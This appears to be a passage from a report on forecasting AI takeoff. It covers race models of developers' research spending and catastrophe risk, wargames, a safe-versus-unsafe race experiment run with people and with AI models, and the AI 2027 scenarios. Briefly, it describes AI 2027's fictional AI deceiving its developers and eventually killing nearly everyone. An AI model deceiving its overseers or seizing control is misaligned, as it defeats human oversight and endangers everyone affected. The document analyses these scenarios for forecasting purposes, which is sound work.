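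Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which was to be spent over several years. The figure is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do most of their work. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, getting it six months sooner would justify spending $25 trillion.

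Potlogea and Ho think the gap is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they cannot identify the gap's main cause. The evidence is weak because the same settings predict that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The planner's $25 trillion investment is worthwhile because of this rapid growth, so reasons to doubt the growth are also reasons to doubt the investment figure.

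Factors missing from the model explain part of the gap. Potlogea and Ho tried a version in which investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and developers do not receive the full benefit of their research. Investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still some thirty times the Stargate commitment. The model does not include other costs, such as robots for physical work and possible new regulations or taxes. It also omits the risk of catastrophe, which would give a planner a reason to go more slowly.

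A more basic problem is that no company has the planner's incentives. The planner can make the whole world save a quarter of its income and counts every benefit to every consumer. A developer has to persuade lenders and shareholders, and keeps only part of the value it creates. Suppose, for illustration, that developers together could keep 2 percent of the $50 trillion. Six months would then be worth $500 billion to them, about the size of Stargate.

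Potlogea and Ho reduced the planner's return on research to allow for benefits that spill over to others, and this change alone barely affected investment in 2025. But the adjustment applies only to research. The planner still counts everything consumers gain from additional chips, so the test does not show what a profit-seeking company would spend on them.

Private incentives could also lead to too much investment. In comments published by Epoch AI, an outside reviewer of the model points out that the people who control AI research ignore both its benefits and its dangers to others. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overspend to secure a monopoly. The $25 trillion figure is therefore a poor forecast of spending and an unreliable measure of underinvestment. A model has to include rivals to predict what companies will do, and it also has to include the dangers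 of AI to judge whether they are going too fast.

### How the research share sets the arrival date

In Gan's race model, three developers each own a stock of compute that doubles every six months. Each puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. With the same amount of compute, AI at level 1 makes research ten times as fast as AI at level 0 does.

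Choosing a research share amounts to choosing an arrival date. Getting from 0 to 1 takes a fixed total of research effort, however a developer spreads it over time. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so effort per month doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. Gan sets the total effort at research share x equal to the effort of a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for 18 months:

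2^(T/12) − 1 = √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a share of 25 percent, the right-hand side is √2 × 1.83 ≈ 2.59. The takeoff time T is therefore 12 × log₂ 3.59, or 22.1 months. Other shares give these times:

| Research share | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months |
| 12.5% | 26.6 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months |
| 1% | 45.6 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

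Halving the research share never adds more than six months, however small the share already is, because compute doubles in that time. This is why a developer that devotes only 0.06 percent of its compute to research can still finish. After 69 months it would own about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, and its research compute would be more than three times what a racing developer used for research on its first day. The 69-month figure assumes that chip purchases keep growing at the same rate for nearly six years. If they slowed, a share this small would delay AI for much longer.

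### The danger and the prize

Gan assumes AI poses two kinds of hazard. One accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the other with each gain in capability, because a stronger model may have properties that nobody expected. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the usual level cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A developer that slows down has therefore done more safety research by the time it reaches dangerous capabilities, but it also spends longer exposed to the monthly hazard at each level of capability.

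In the main case, racing leads to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of takeoff. If any of the three developers causes a catastrophe, all three get nothing. Otherwise, each has a business worth one unit, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent when all three arrive at the same time.

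Consider a developer deciding whether to take one month longer. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which makes 2.75 percent in all. By slowing down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing down together. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up, by at least

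3 × 0.0275 = 0.0825.

The threshold is much lower under a common rule that sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff. One of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so the group loses only the 0.25 percent from delay. A reduction of 0.0025 is therefore enough to justify delay, whereas the racing developer needs a reduction 33 times as large.

Gan then removes the two causes of racing separately. In one version the prize goes to a random developer regardless of speed. In another the prize still rewards speed, but each developer counts all the harm its research does to its rivals as well as to itself.

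| | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts the harm to rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Prize does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap. If developers already count the harm to their rivals, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm will take more risk for the same prize. Averaged over both orders,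 the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

In a lower-risk case, where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 percent, and the harm developers impose on one another matters more than the prize. The gap itself shrinks to 21 points.

The last row of the table is probably a better guide to what a national rule could do. Gan caps the delay at 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US developers stopped. Within that limit, the common rule lengthens takeoff from 18 to 30 months and still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the benefit of the 69-month path requires foreign developers to slow down too.

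The number of developers also affects speed. With two developers, the research share is 11 percent and takeoff lasts about 28 months. With four or five, the research share rises to 95 percent and takeoff lasts 14.6 months. In Gan's model each new developer brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock among more firms.

The model probably exaggerates how far competition could push the research share. If 95 percent goes to research and 5 percent to safety, nothing is left for customers. The developers in Gan's model can accept this because their payoffs do not include customer revenue, but a real company that dropped its customers could not pay for its chips.

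### A fitted speed

The worked example behind Gan's 18-month figure is a weak basis for a forecast. The AI Futures Project gave its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain about takeoff speed". The same example supplied the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the three developers, and the estimate that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan used the 40 percent figure to set the productivity of safety research.

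Gan also fitted the strength of the contest to the assumed 50 percent research share. At that share, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Impatience and the neglected harm to rivals account for a threshold of only 0.0075, so the contest had to account for the rest. Because the speed was assumed, the model explains why developers might choose it but does not predict it.

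An independent prediction would require a fairly exact measurement of how much early arrival matters in the contest. If it mattered half as much as Gan assumes, the research share would fall to 8 percent and takeoff would last 29 months, compared with 14.6 months if it mattered twice as much. A forecaster could try to estimate this effect from customer switching, as with β in Fudenberg and Koh's model, use it to predict the research share, and check the prediction against company accounts.

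The accounts are only a loose check on the assumed research share of 50 percent. Gan's racing developers use 45 percent of their compute for customers, while paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. The true research share may be above 50 percent, although some of the remainder could be internal use or service to people who do not pay. Gan finds that the assumed share has little effect on the comparison with the common rule. Refitting the model to a research share of 25 or 75 percent changes the risk under racing to 66 or 79 percent, and the contest still accounts for at least 90 percent of the gap when it is removed first.

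The size of the danger matters more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers would put more than half of their compute into research even with no contest, because the danger is too small to make them wait. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk from AI, though the questions were not about a full-speed takeoff. Developers with similar beliefs would race even without a commercial prize for coming first.

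Two developers may therefore choose the same speed even though one knows the danger is great and races for the prize anyway, while the other thinks the danger is small. New evidence of danger might slow the second considerably, but the first already accepts a high risk and might need a rule that binds its rivals before it slows down. The fitted model cannot distinguish these cases because it assigns everyone the same estimate of the danger.

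### Takeoffs too short for the model

Gan's fit fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months because the same total danger is spread over less time. Each month at a given capability is then more dangerous, which makes waiting less attractive.

With an 18-month takeoff, if every developer delays by a month, cumulative hazard falls by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and rises by 0.026 through longer exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the reduction is nearly the same, at 0.110, but longer exposure adds 0.064, so the net gain from waiting is little more than half as large. The net gain also shrinks as the research share rises beyond 16 percent. A developer whose rivals chose 50 percent would then do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by putting everything it could into research.

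The failure concerns the assumed research share, and the model still predicts that developers would race. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it, developers facing a 9-month takeoff raise their research share to 95 percent and finish in 7 months.

The limit matters because 13 months is well within the range that forecasters consider likely. Gan notes that the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. Lifland and colleagues think that top-expert-dominating AI may well arrive before 2028. If it does, and the Automated Coder had not arrived when they published in mid-November 2026, takeoff would last less than 14 months. The fitted model is therefore least reliable for fast takeoffs, where a developer's choice of speed would matter most.

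### Open publication, lone restraint and safety audits

Gan finds that racing developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability research immediately. No developer could then get ahead of its rivals. Each developer's research would move everyone's AI forward together, so the benefits and dangers of its extra effort would spread across the industry in the same proportion. Developers would therefore weigh benefits against dangers as they would under the common rule, and their average research share would fall to 0.06 percent.

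This result depends on developers cutting their research once it stops giving them an advantage. If they kept their research budgets and pooled their findings, progress would presumably speed up. The result also depends on developers publishing all their findings without delay, because waiting a few months or withholding any research would restore part of the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model omits.

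Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. When one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted, so most of the reduction comes from the cautious developer's own models.

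Rivals might not make even this modest response. With Gan's numbers, they do not respond to small cuts near the 50 percent share. If the prize were smaller relative to the developers' other business, rivals would speed up, because they would gain more from the opening the cautious developer left.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three developers would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it. But in Gan's model, developers choose their research share once and cannot respond if a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can respond, and they sometimes keep to a joint pace without a rule. Gan's result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt pledges that nobody can check than pledges between developers that watch each other closely.

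Gan criticizes the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 for leaving the reward for speed in place. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. If audits made every developer devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the racing developers would raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to about 4 percent.

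Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If productivity rose by 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged research share. Developers would respond by raising the share to 61 percent, bringing the risk back up to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. It seems plausible that developers would speed up, but the 25 percent case again leaves no compute for customers, so a real company would probably have less room to do so.

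### What growing compute does to delay

Three companion papers by Gan use the same description of takeoff to study rules and agreements. They share its 18-month estimate and its assumptions about danger, so their results are not independent support for the race model.

One asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows. Bringing it within the limit means halving the hazard 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes into safety:

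5.8 × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months

Gan calculates that no policy can keep both promises within the 30-month limit on development if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured that productivity. If it is high enough, a developer can spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow the original schedule with a smaller research share.

Another paper considers where the compute for safety research should come from. Taking it from customers does not change the date of any milestone. If customers lost 11.5 percent of the value of their services during takeoff, and the developer did more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent. Taking compute from capability research also gives safety research more time, but it delays the finished AI and whatever customers would gain from it.

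Gan finds that the choice depends on how much of the compute could serve customers after takeoff. If customers could use all of it, delay would sacrifice a lot of value, so the cut should come from customers' compute. When capability research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, the cut should come from research instead, because it would cause little delay. These results describe what a regulator could achieve with an obedient developer, not what a company would choose, because the developer in this model has no goals of its own.

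As compute grows, a single developer loses less by delaying, but an international pause becomes harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. These gains disappear as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

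During a joint pause, both countries keep adding chips, which they could use for a secret advance. After 24 months, the follower would need less than six months to catch up. This shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and eventually monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Even when an agreement is possible, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race.

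The exact dates depend on national payoffs that Gan assumes, but the effect of growing compute does not. An agreement that also limited purchases of new chips would give each country longer to respond to a secret advance, but would leave it with fewer chips to serve customers in the meantime.

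## Wargames, scenarios and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can avoid putting a number on every payoff by running wargames, in which people play the developers and make their decisions. Scenario writers can use those decisions to fill in parts of the future that trends in compute and benchmarks don't determine.

### How a wargame produces a forecast

In an AI wargame, each player or team runs a company or a government. The organisers give every team resources and aims, some of which are secret from the other teams. Each turn covers a few months or years, and in it the teams negotiate, decide how to use their resources and give orders to an umpire. The umpire works out the results from the rules, dice rolls and personal judgement, then tells each team which results it could observe.

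The behavioural part of the forecast, such as who races and who breaks an agreement, comes from the players' choices. The umpire's rules set the technical part, including how much AI speeds up research and how likely a rushed model is to cause harm. If players build superhuman AI by 2027 under rules that make this possible, their choices are evidence of what people would do in such a world, but not evidence that AI will advance that fast.

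Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running role-play games about the future of AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced an early version and cited role-play's record as a forecasting tool in business, medicine and politics. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, and its four teams typically represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

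Gruetzemacher and other facilitators later drew lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours over four years. They found that races were destabilising, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These lessons are the facilitators' reflections on their own game. To turn them into probabilities, a forecaster would need to know how often teams made each choice when they had the chance.

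Such counts are informative only if there are many games. If no team made a particular choice in 43 independent games, a forecaster could be 95 percent confident that the chance of that choice in the next game was below 7 percent. After four games, the limit would be 53 percent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise in which players formed a mock committee of senior US security officials and responded to an AI crisis. Games that share rules and facilitators are not fully independent, so the true limits are higher.

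The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, based on the pace of *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session whose roles included the US President, the President's chief of staff, and one person representing the entire AI safety field. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, so the AI may be both the least realistic role and the one that matters most at the end of the game.

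### An AI race for money

Experiments with simpler games can measure choices more precisely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, with each person representing a company. In total, 340 people completed the race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

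Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

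We can use these rules to calculate each player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under the stopping rule. The table compares those earnings with how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round. The last column gives predictions from the researchers' evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports these predictions for the main setting.

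| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Participants' Unsafe choices | Model's Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% | 2% |

Participants responded much less to the risk than the model predicted. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent made all-Unsafe play nearly worthless, but it reduced the share of Unsafe choices by only eight percentage points. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to the data only by adding so much noise that earnings had little influence on which strategies spread.

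It made sense to choose Unsafe occasionally, even at the highest risk, so if players made a mistake, it was choosing Unsafe so often. A player whose rival always chose Safe could choose Unsafe once in nine rounds and win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. They would expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

The experiment supported neither of its two main preregistered hypotheses. Participants did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent version later.

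They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Whether players who fell behind took more risks depended on which other factors the analysis included, and in a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Because the researchers found these patterns after the planned tests had failed, another experiment should confirm them before forecasters rely on them.

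Copying matters for the theory of pacing because developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only if each expects the other to respond in kind. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results do not show how people behave when one developer's recklessness could ruin everyone.

### AI models as players

AI models can play the same game cheaply and as often as a researcher likes. Pham and colleagues had seven models play it and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants. Humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Someone who used a single model to forecast developers' behaviour could therefore predict a cautious industry or a reckless one, depending on the model.

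GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. The researchers sorted all the players' sequences of moves into eleven patterns. The humans' games included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's included only two. Hundreds of games between copies of one model may therefore contain less variety than a few dozen games between people.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in the lead. Adding a description of an executive with a high tolerance for risk raised that to 63 percent. A wargame designer who writes such descriptions for AI players may be deciding the result in advance.

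How well the models understood the race is also unclear. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but until researchers test them, a sensible-looking series of moves is weak evidence that a model was pursuing the prize.

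### From players to executives

The best evidence that role-play can predict real decisions comes from outside AI. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six conflicts would decide. Game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, people using their unaided judgement 28 percent, and groups acting out the conflict 64 percent. By interacting, the role-players apparently picked up on something that people missed when they thought about each side separately. However, they chose from a short list of decisions in situations that people already understood, whereas in an AI race nobody has a complete list of the options or knows what the technology will do.

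Executives also face pressures that are hard to recreate in a game. A player who pauses development does not have to pay for billions of dollars of unused compute or explain the decision to shareholders, so pausing may look easier than it is. Players also face no lasting consequences when a gamble fails, which may encourage recklessness. Nobody has measured either of these opposing biases for AI developers.

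The choice of players matters as well. People who volunteer for an AI exercise probably think more about AI's dangers than the average executive or official does. One participant in an AI Futures exercise thought the Chinese team could have been bolder. Another was frustrated that the game master had to rule quickly on creative plans, which limits what players can usefully try.

Wargames are therefore more useful for finding options and reactions than for estimating how often they will occur. If several groups of players independently find the same way to break an agreement, a forecaster should take that possibility seriously. But if half the groups break the agreement, it doesn't follow that real governments have a 50 percent chance of doing so. Players who have worked in government or at an AI company should make more informative choices, though even a former executive no longer has the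 job at stake.

### How *AI 2027* reaches its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people when they wrote *AI 2027*. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Unlike fitting a curve to past benchmark scores, this method makes each period's decisions depend on what companies and governments have already done.

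AI 2027 has two endings that start from roughly the same premises. The race ending was written first, followed by a more hopeful alternative. The endings split in late 2027, when researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs that their best AI is deceiving them while a Chinese rival is close behind. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must choose between continuing at full speed and slowing down. If they continue, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, whereas slowing down lets them build a safer system and keep control.

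The technology is the same in both versions of *AI 2027* until the vote, so a forecast that gave only the date of superhuman AI would leave out the difference between them. *AI 2027* describes what follows from each outcome of the vote but doesn't estimate how likely either one is.

A detailed scenario is also unlikely to come true in full, even if every step is plausible. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore present their scenario as one of many possible futures.

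The European think tank CFG instead tried to cover many futures. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the US and China both launch huge national projects. CFG started with all 512 combinations of answers, discarded those that its staff found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. The resulting report, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, presents five core scenarios.

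CFG ruled out an escalating US-China race unless AI had first accelerated AI research, because it judged that governments would otherwise see too little reason to race. This judgement about incentives removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG also dropped some combinations it considered plausible, because others were more useful to policymakers. The number of surviving scenarios with a given feature is therefore not evidence of how likely that feature is, and CFG states that its scenarios are not predictions.

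### Grading the predictions of behaviour

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the descriptive predictions in *AI 2027* were on pace, while its measurable quantities lagged behind. But some of those quantities depend on people's choices as well as on what the technology can do, so a lag doesn't necessarily mean that the technology advanced more slowly than predicted. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as the scenario had predicted, even though the company's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

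Training runs are another example. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains a model with about 200 times the compute used for GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although they were very unsure. Total compute had grown mostly on schedule, so the difference, if real, came from how developers chose to use it.

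By August 2026, two predictions about strategy had also failed. In the first, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) summarises it, China realises that a lack of compute is putting it behind and sends all its new AI chips to one development zone, which then holds about a tenth of the world's AI compute. In reality, the Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects in this way. The second failed because leading companies' security was weaker than in the scenario.

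The date makes the prediction about China hard to grade. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and placed the consolidation in mid-2026, about 15 months later. If events move at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the consolidation would take 20 months and be due in December 2026. So even if China had not consolidated its projects by August, the prediction could have been wrong only about the timing. A prediction such as "China will consolidate its projects within six months of AI doubling the speed of research" would help distinguish a late consolidation from a wrong prediction, because it ties the decision to its cause.

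Developers' incentives make the failed prediction about security less surprising. Strict security slows a company's researchers, and the company alone bears that loss, while much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on its country or the public. Both failures suggest that the scenario's decision-makers recognised the strategic importance of AI sooner than real ones did.

This method has also had successes. In a scenario from August 2021, Kokotajlo anticipated sweeping US controls on AI chip exports more than a year before the government imposed them. Few benchmark trends at the time would have suggested that government decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the same scenario got many other things wrong.

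### Forecasting the choice, then the date

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by estimating the probability of each choice and then the date that would follow from it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) illustrate the second step in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which examines how METR's time horizons would change if developers' compute grew more slowly.

In their model, the length of task that an AI can do depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Developers improve the software by running experiments, which also need compute. If ideas become harder to find at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. Provided that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the result is

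future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

where each growth rate counts doublings per year. If compute doubles half as often, time horizons also double half as often.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

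A slowdown delays harder milestones longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If, for example, a slowdown changed the doubling time from 7 months to 14, a milestone four doublings away when it began would arrive 28 months late, and one twelve doublings away would arrive 84 months late. A developer's spending plans could therefore have little effect on a forecast of the next milestone but a very large effect on a forecast of the last one.

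The model assumes that extra research labour, whether human or AI, cannot speed up software progress without more compute. It therefore excludes a takeoff driven by software alone. The researchers checked one part of the model against two families of language models and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model requires, but they did not consider the evidence decisive. The seven-year delay thus depends on compute growth slowing as OpenAI projected and on AI not beginning to accelerate research by other means.

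Forecasters can estimate the probabilities of the choices themselves with a conditional tree, a method that the Forecasting Research Institute tested on AI risk in 2024. Its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three generalist forecasters with excellent records which earlier events would most change their view of the final outcome. The interviews produced 75 questions, which the researchers compared by how much the answer to each would be expected to change a forecast.

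A small invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose that a milestone has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if compute keeps growing quickly and a 10 percent chance if it does not. If fast growth has a 60 percent chance, the overall forecast is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52 percent.

Learning what developers chose to spend on would move the forecast to either 80 or 10 percent, an average change of about 34 points, while a new benchmark result might move it by only three. The question about developers' spending therefore belongs near the top of the tree, and a forecaster trying to improve the estimate should study developers' incentives before studying another benchmark.

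A forecast conditional on a developer's choice may reflect the reasons for that choice as well as its effect. If developers cut spending because AI had disappointed them, a milestone would be late partly because of the cut and partly because of whatever had made AI disappointing. If a government forced the same cut while AI was improving quickly, the delay would be shorter. Forecasters should therefore say whether they mean "if spending slows for any reason" or "if a rule slows spending and nothing else changes".

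### When the condition never happens

If developers never pause, nobody can score a forecast of what would happen during a pause. A forecaster who describes five mutually exclusive choices and gives a date for each will learn at most whether one of those dates was right. Forecasters may also be careless about the choices they consider unlikely, since they do not expect anyone to check those forecasts.

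It helps to score the probability of the choice separately. A forecaster who repeatedly gives pauses a 30 percent chance of starting within a year will build a track record even if no pause occurs. Forecasters can also predict early steps whose outcomes will be known soon, such as whether two companies agree to let inspectors see their use of compute.

A formula that covers several scenarios can still be wrong about the one that happens. Whitfill and colleagues' rule covers both fast and slow compute growth, and they found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. METR's revised data put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, so under the rule, research compute should have grown about as fast. Gan's figure for training compute is only fourfold a year. Unless research compute has grown much faster than that, something else is now contributing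 to progress, and the seven-year delay is probably too long. METR's assessment that AI had accelerated Anthropic's research supports this explanation.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

Publishing a forecast can change the decisions it predicts. If OpenAI's managers believed that their spending plans implied a seven-year delay, they would have a reason to raise more money, and the forecast might then look wrong because they had acted on it. Readers of *AI 2027* include policymakers such as US Vice President JD Vance, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Wargames can also change the decisions of players who later advise governments or run companies. More than 200 people, including policymakers, have taken part in the AI Futures Project's exercise, according to a listing by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

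Accurate public forecasts are still possible. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often find a prediction that remains correct after publication. Suppose developers respond to warnings of a race by cooperating more, so that publishing a probability p of a race makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.5p. If a forecaster announces 90 percent, the true probability falls to 45 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent is correct because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

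An AI race may have more than one such prediction. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each developer sees the other's progress a year late, a developer does better to hold back at first if it thinks its rival is at least 33 percent likely to cooperate. If both developers believed a published forecast of 20 percent, they would both race, and if they believed one of 50 percent, they would both hold back, so the forecaster would be helping to choose the outcome. Neither of those forecasts would be accurate, but a forecast of 0 percent or 100 percent could come true if both developers believed it.

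This problem is smaller for forecasts that estimate a milestone's date under each choice developers could make, because a warning about racing may change whether developers race but does not change how much research the milestone requires.

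## What developers' spending and use of compute reveal

Unlike a player in a wargame, a company can go bankrupt if it builds too many data centres, so its spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its public statements are. Forecasters can use total spending to estimate how much companies expect AI to earn. They can also use the way a developer divides its compute to see how much it gives up today for better models later.

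### From spending to belief

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. A rational company invests only if it expects to get its money back with an adequate return, so its spending implies a minimum expected profit. Suppose that a company spends $100 billion on chips that last four years, and that its shareholders require a return of 15 percent a year. To break even, the chips must earn about $35 billion in each of the four years:

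100 × 0.15 ÷ (1 − 1.15⁻⁴) ≈ 35

The $35 billion is an average over possible outcomes. The company would make the same investment if it were certain of $35 billion a year, saw an even chance of $70 billion or nothing, or saw a 10 percent chance of $350 billion. A forecaster who knows only the spending can't tell whether a company has a dependable product or is betting on an unlikely success.

A company may also invest to protect its existing profit. This can be rational, but it can mislead anyone who treats the company's spending as a forecast of AI's usefulness. If the chips must be worth $35 billion a year to the company, and rivals would take $20 billion a year of its existing profit if it didn't invest, the chips need to bring in only $15 billion a year of new profit. A forecaster who inferred that AI would create $35 billion a year of new value would be wrong by more than a factor of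 two.

Cheap capital reduces the profit required from chips less than it does for longer-lasting assets. If shareholders accepted a 5 percent return instead of 15 percent, the chips would still have to earn $28 billion a year, because most of that money goes to replacing equipment that soon wears out. The same change would halve the profit required from a building that lasts 20 years.

### The 170 percent boom

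*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies this reasoning to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centres. The five companies' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company and analyst forecasts imply $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027.

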